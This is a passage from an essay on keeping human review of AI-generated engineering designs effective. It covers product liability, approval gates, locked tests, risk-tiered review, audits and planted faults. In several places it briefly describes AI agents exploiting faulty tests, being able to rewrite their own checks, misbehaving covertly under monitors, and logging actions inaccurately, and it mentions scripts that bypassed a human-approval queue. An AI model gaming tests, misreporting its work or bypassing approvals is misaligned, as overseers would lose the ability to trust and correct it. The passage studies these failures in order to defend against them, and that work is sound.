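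Strict product liability is one reply to the first of these complaints. Someone injured by a product must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless. The claim does not depend on whether an engineer read the design, skimmed it or never saw it. The commentary's argument is therefore much stronger for negligence claims, where the court must ask what a careful company would have done.

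The EU's new product liability directive strengthens this reply. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product expressly includes software and digital manufacturing files, such as the file that directs a machine to cut a bracket. A company that has a product designed by someone else still counts as a manufacturer, so an aircraft maker could not escape liability by blaming its design system. A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person either.

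The directive also changes what a claimant has to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it will struggle if it has few records and no one who can explain the bracket's design.

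In most cases, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company could not escape liability this way merely because its own engineers had never understood the design.

The directive closes only part of the gap. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their property or private data, but it doesn't compensate companies for lost business. If a fault in StrongDM's software let a thief into a corporate customer's systems, whether the customer could recover most of its loss would probably depend on the contract and its disclaimer. It is also uncertain whether an injured passenger could claim against the maker of a design system, which is itself a software product but not a component of the aircraft. American law is even less settled.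 Many courts judge a design by whether a reasonable, safer alternative existed, which again raises the question of what the designer should have considered. Courts also differ on whether software is a product.

Strict liability can also give a company a reason to keep reviewing designs without being ordered to. In the earlier example, a bad design caused 50 in damage, the company paid for only 20, and it dropped a perfect review once the delay cost more than 2. If the company has to pay the full 50, the review is worth 5 to it, the same as it is worth to everyone together.

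Liability gives a company reason to prevent harm only if victims can trace the harm to its product and the company can pay. A company without insurance will behave as though a bad design could do no more damage than the company's assets are worth. Liability also falls on the company, usually years later, and may not affect the engineer who approved the design. A licensed engineer's duty of responsible charge, however, applies to a named person, and an aircraft must be certified before anyone flies in it.

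## Arrangements that keep human review effective

A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to review AI-made designs, but it still has to organise the work so that its engineers can find faults and act on them. Under any arrangement, review can become a formality. Evidence on how well these arrangements work is limited. It comes mostly from software and single demonstrations, and no published trial seems to have compared the arrangements on physical designs.

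### Approval before work continues

A company can make its design system stop for a person's approval at fixed stages, such as the concept, the main dimensions and the finished design. This keeps the system from building weeks of work on a bad early choice and lets engineers object while changes are still easy to make. However, each stop adds waiting time.

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates human approval of key decisions in the design of a small rocket thrust chamber, the part of an engine where the propellants burn and expand through a nozzle. An AI agent plans the work and runs conventional engineering programs, but a person must approve the concept, the final design, any simulation that needs a lot of computing, and any important change to the requirements, models or safety limits.

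The chamber was to burn liquid oxygen and kerosene and produce 500 newtons of thrust. The agent proposed operating conditions, and the engineer confirmed them in a single message. The message also allowed the agent to use a mixture with more fuel if it could not find a way to keep the chamber cool, as long as it did not change the chamber pressure. The agent tried 74 cooling layouts with the most efficient mixture, and none met every limit. It then switched to a mixture with more fuel, and eight of 70 layouts met every limit. Because the engineer had already allowed this change, the agent did not have to contact the engineer again before its first full report.

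Permission in advance removes much of the waiting, but the engineer agreed to the change before knowing which mixture the agent would choose or how much it would reduce performance. That seems acceptable when the permission is this narrow. Permission to change whatever is necessary would make the later approvals close to meaningless.

The final approval has a subtler weakness, which is that it depends on which measurements are counted. The agent compares a quick prediction of each injector's spray angle with a detailed simulation and rejects the design if they differ by more than 5%. For the winning design they differed by 3.5%. But the software had flagged three of the ten simulated moments as hard to measure, and without those three the difference is 5.1%, enough to reject the design. He and colleagues disclose both figures and base the decision on all ten moments. An engineer who saw only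 the word "passed" would have had no reason to check the flagged moments. The demonstration was also done entirely in simulation, and the chamber would still need material tests, flow tests and test firings.

People also approve things out of habit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests replacing "Have you reviewed this?" with a question that a reviewer cannot easily answer without looking at the evidence. For the tailplane bracket, the question could be which direction the largest load acts in and which line of the specification gives it. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which measures that forced them to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, while explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so a company that lets its engineers vote on the approval form may end up with an ineffective one.

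### Approvals that lapse when the design changes

Early approval is of little use if the design then changes. Some FAA engineers reviewed the 737 MAX using an outdated description of MCAS, and an AI system that revises its design every day could repeatedly leave reviewers with outdated information.

RocketAgent records what each dimension, file and decision depends on. When an engineer accepts a change, the software marks everything that depends on it as out of date and keeps outdated files out of later simulations. The team tested this in three scenarios, with the checks on and off. After a small change in the fuel mixture, the software marked 24 items across 11 stages of the work as out of date with the checks on, and none with them off. When the team submitted an outdated geometry file for stress analysis, the software blocked it with the checks on and accepted it with them off. These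 tests followed a script and stopped before any simulation ran, so they show that the mechanism works in three chosen cases, but not how often it would miss something in a long project.

A company could make its engineers' signatures lapse in the same way. It would have to pay for repeated reviews, and if one small change cancelled twenty signatures, engineers would be tempted to renew them without reviewing the work. The record also covers only the dependencies that somebody has entered.

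### Requirements and tests the system cannot change

A design system that can rewrite its own tests can pass all of them. StrongDM's agents had a similar opportunity, which is one reason the team put its scenarios where the agents couldn't see them. In RocketAgent, separate programs apply the numerical limits, and only an engineer may authorise a change to a safety limit. But the agent could edit code and configuration files, so the demonstration doesn't show that these controls would stop an agent that tried to get around them.

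*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet-engine parts that employs Pradas-Gómez. An AI agent reads the company's written procedure, prepares the data and decides which programs to run. Tools already verified by the company do the calculations, and an engineer supervises the work and judges the result.

The team tried this on one real kind of task, preparing the loads for a strength check on a structure at the rear of an engine. The engine maker's new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. The file format and attachment point names had changed, the units were imperial instead of metric, and there was a separate instruction to multiply certain forces by 1.04. Wrong units or a forgotten factor would have produced wrong loads without any error message. The agent handled all four differences correctly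 in all 10 runs.

Ten successes are weaker evidence than they sound. The lowest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of successes in a row)

Ten successes in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 74%. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take 299 successes in a row. The ten runs also all used the same task. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend that a company run each test case at least ten times before it starts using an AI design agent, and more for critical work. They also recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions, the tools or the written procedure changes.

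Of the two engineers who supervised the agent, one approved a seven-step plan, let the agent finish, and then inspected its program and output files. The other, who was new to such agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both got the same correct answer. The agent made no mistakes, so the trial did not test whether either engineer would have caught one.

Calculations done in verified tools can still be wrong, because the agent writes the program that prepares the tools' inputs. If that program converts units incorrectly, even a reliable tool will process the wrong loads. An engineer who trusts the result because the tool is verified is not reviewing the agent's part of the work.

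Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that supervising agents may exhaust engineers, and that they may lose skills they used to maintain through routine work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests one remedy, which is to have people make a share of the decisions themselves. For example, a stress office could size one bracket in twenty without AI.

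A locked test can still be wrong. Vaid's agents exploited a faulty test without needing to rewrite it, and a locked test with up and down swapped will keep rejecting good brackets. The system therefore needs a way to report bad tests, and somebody has to read the reports. If engineers grant every request to relax a limit, the system effectively controls its own requirements again.

### Agents propose, tools check, engineers authorise

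Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, propose storing the design of a chemical plant as text files under version control, the method programmers use to record every change to a program. Under this proposal, called Plant-as-Code, engineers would define each fact, such as a flow rate, only once, and everything calculated from it would link back to it. At present, engineers copy such figures by hand between diagrams, simulations and equipment lists, and the copies stop matching.

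If an engineer asked for 20% more production, agents would propose changes on a separate branch of the design, leaving the official version untouched. Software would check that the files are well formed and that every valve on the diagram also appears in the 3D model. Further checks would cover mass and energy balances, equipment limits, relief valves and safety distances. An engineer would then review the evidence and accept or reject the changes.

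Each proposal would also report which checks had run and which had not. This could be the most useful feature for a reviewer with little time, who could concentrate on the questions no tool had examined. For example, an experienced engineer can see at a glance whether a piping layout will be easy to maintain, but would struggle to write that down as a rule. Schweidtmann and Demeyer would let AI reviewers comment on such matters, but would treat the comments as evidence for a person to weigh.

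Published demonstrations cover only parts of this workflow. Demeyer, who founded a company that develops software for it, has run early industrial pilots and says they point to substantially faster design, but the paper gives no figures. The paper also warns that, under its own proposal, engineers may come to trust the agents too much, and that a mistake in a template or check shared by many plants would affect them all. It calls verification the limiting step, and a queue would form wherever agents proposed changes faster than engineers could authorise them.

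### Depth of review set by possible harm

Reviewers can shorten the queue by spending most of their time where a fault could do the most damage. In an earlier example, agents produced 40 changes a day, each needing a half-hour review, and the reviewers had 15 hours for 20 hours of work. Suppose only eight of the changes could cause serious harm. If those get 90 minutes each and the other 32 get automated checks and a five-minute look, the reviews take 14.7 hours in total. That fits within the 15 hours available and gives the dangerous changes three times as much review time.

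Aviation already grades software by the harm its failure could cause. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain ones. An experiment cited by Jarmak offers some support for this approach. Human overseers who saw only the cases flagged by an automated monitor helped detect about 15% more misbehaviour by AI agents than overseers who spread their attention over everything, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment misbehaved covertly, so the gain may not carry over to design faults. At that false-alarm rate, people would also receive 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

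The arrangement fails if someone underestimates the harm a part could do, as Boeing did with MCAS. A project team that is behind schedule has a motive to rate its changes as harmless, so people outside the team should set the rating or at least check it. They need time for this too, because they can't judge the potential harm without some understanding of the part.

### Designs in forms that people can analyse

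A company can also make each review quicker by restricting the system to kinds of design that its engineers know how to analyse. For example, it might allow brackets with solid arms but forbid webs of forty struts. This addresses the difficulty of understanding the design itself, and is one way to follow the principle of explainable design that Göpfert and colleagues proposed.

In RocketAgent, the agent chose the number, width and depth of the cooling channels, but the chamber had to use an established kind of cooling, in which fuel flows through channels in the wall before it burns. The nozzle was a plain cone. A rocket engineer can check such a design with standard methods and would know where similar chambers have failed.

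Limiting an AI to familiar forms may exclude the best design. When none of the first 74 cooling layouts worked, the agent gave up the most efficient mixture. He and colleagues point out that the search covered only certain shapes within a fixed budget, so a workable layout may exist outside those limits. Engineers probably find more faults when they review familiar forms, but no study seems to have measured how many more.

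Exceptions can weaken this restriction, even when there is a good reason for each one. A company could limit them by allowing an unfamiliar design only if it saves enough weight or money to justify a much longer review. The restriction can also fail without exceptions, because a plant made of ten thousand simple parts may still be too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole.

### Output limited by review capacity

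Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the work exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. These limits address the failure at the software firm that set out to double its output, where a growing share of changes got no human review. They have a visible drawback, because an expensive design system stands idle while people review its work.

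The limit should count hours of review work instead of designs. If the company allows 30 changes a day, agents or their managers can merge two changes into one, and the reviewers will have as much to read as before. Naito proposes scoring each submission by features that a computer can count, such as its length and number of references, and capping the total score. A design office might count load cases, connections to other parts and lines of changed code. Nobody has to judge a design's quality to calculate the score, so enforcing the limit does not use up reviewers' time.

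Some institutions have begun to limit how much they accept for review. Naito reports that in 2026 the research-paper site arXiv restricted each submitter to two submissions a month. In Naito's simulations, scoring and capping the review load delayed reviewer overload by a median of three years compared with only expanding review capacity. The simulations use assumed growth rates, and in most runs the advantage disappears if the cap's effect on the load fades within about six years.

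A limit of this kind is easy to weaken. A manager can raise it the week before a deadline, or leave it alone but assume that a review takes 20 minutes when it used to take 30. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule the system. A drop in time per review while the limit stays the same would be an early sign of trouble.

### Random deep audits

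In a deep audit, an engineer who had no part in the original review works through a finished design again from the requirements, perhaps for several days. Choosing designs at random prevents anyone from knowing in advance which ones will be audited. This matters if a design system or a hurried engineer has learned what the ordinary review tends to miss. The auditor also sees designs that no person reviewed because an automated monitor did not flag them or their harm rating was low. Jarmak recommends sampling such cases because a company otherwise cannot estimate what its monitor misses.

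Suppose 2% of a large number of designs have a serious fault, and the company audits 50 of them. Each audited design has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of drawing at least one faulty design is therefore about 64%. But the auditor also has to notice the fault. In general,

chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − share faulty × share the auditor finds)^(number of audits)

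An auditor who finds half the faults lowers the chance to about 39%.

| Designs audited | Auditor finds every fault | Auditor finds half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

An auditor who finds half the faults has to examine about twice as many designs as one who finds them all to have the same chance of catching a fault. Giving auditors more time may be cheaper than ordering more audits.

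By the same formula, if a perfect auditor checks 50 designs and finds no faults, as many as 6% of all the designs could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. With an auditor who detects only half of faults, the figure is 12%. At two days each, the 50 audits would take one engineer about five months. Audits therefore make most sense as a check on the whole process. When an auditor finds a serious fault, the company should look for the same cause in the unaudited designs and ask why the first reviewer missed the fault.

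The case for audits rests mainly on this arithmetic, and published results from AI design work are lacking. Audits lose their value if managers choose convenient designs to audit, warn the team beforehand or cut the time allowed. They also lose much of their value if the auditor relies on the same software as the first review. A rig test or a hand calculation is a better check because it can give a different result from the software.

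### Planted faults

The audit calculation depends on the share of faults that reviewers find. A company can measure this share by having someone outside the review team put known faults into designs, such as a swapped sign or a missing load case, and record how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct way to detect nominal review, since a reviewer who approves every design without reading it will catch none.

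Planting known faults in designs lets a company estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss, which it can't work out from the number they catch alone. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and find 30 real faults in the same month. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 of them, and reviewers missed 20. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of missed faults between about 7 and 53.

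Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many faults reviewers catch under their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 faults in a quiet week and 12 in an ordinary one, the problem is mostly the workload. If they catch 12 both times, they probably need training or better evidence.

Planted faults may also help keep reviewers alert. In the visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. It is unknown whether adding a few faults would help engineers miss fewer real ones.

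Planting faults in designs to test reviewers takes up their time and risks letting a planted fault into a real product. The company needs to keep a list of the faults and block the release of any design that contains one. It should also count how often reviewers reject sound designs, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The measurement is worthless if the planted faults are all of a familiar kind, or if managers choose easy ones to get a good score.

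A measured detection rate is a much better basis than an approval rate for deciding when a system needs less supervision. Jarmak cites a practitioner's rule that an agent may act without approval on a type of task once people have accepted about 95% of its proposals unchanged. But an agent would reach that threshold fastest if its reviewers accepted proposals without ever opening the files.

### A test for effective review

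*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can oversee a system effectively only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. The analysis is philosophical, not experimental, but it leads to a test that a company can apply to any of these arrangements. Review is effective if the reviewer has the time, knowledge, evidence and authority to reject a design, and sometimes does reject one.

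Review time is the easiest condition to check. The company can divide the hours its reviewers have by the number of designs they approve. If that leaves four minutes for a forty-page stress report, the rest of the arrangement makes little difference. Reviewers also have to stay attentive, which few people can do through a long day of nearly identical approvals.

Knowledge means that the reviewer could recognise a fault in this kind of design. Two ways to test this are asking the reviewer to predict where a bracket will break and planting faults in designs for them to find.

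Reviewers need evidence other than the design system's own account of its work. In one of the trials by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering a pizza logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items. Similarly, an engineer who reads an AI's summary of a rig test needs the measurements to check whether the summary is accurate.

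Reviewers may have formal authority that has no effect in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Jarmak's own systems contained two examples. Scripts could bypass a queue that was supposed to hold actions for human approval, and another safeguard silently stopped working when a program it needed was missing. Jarmak recommends sending a real rejection through the process to see whether the work stops. Authority may also affect knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, overseers who had been given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

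An engineer who has the authority to reject a design may never use it if their bonus depends on delivery dates. A year without a rejection may mean that reviewers are unwilling to refuse, or that all the designs were good. The company can find out which by planting a serious fault in a design and seeing whether anyone refuses to sign it.
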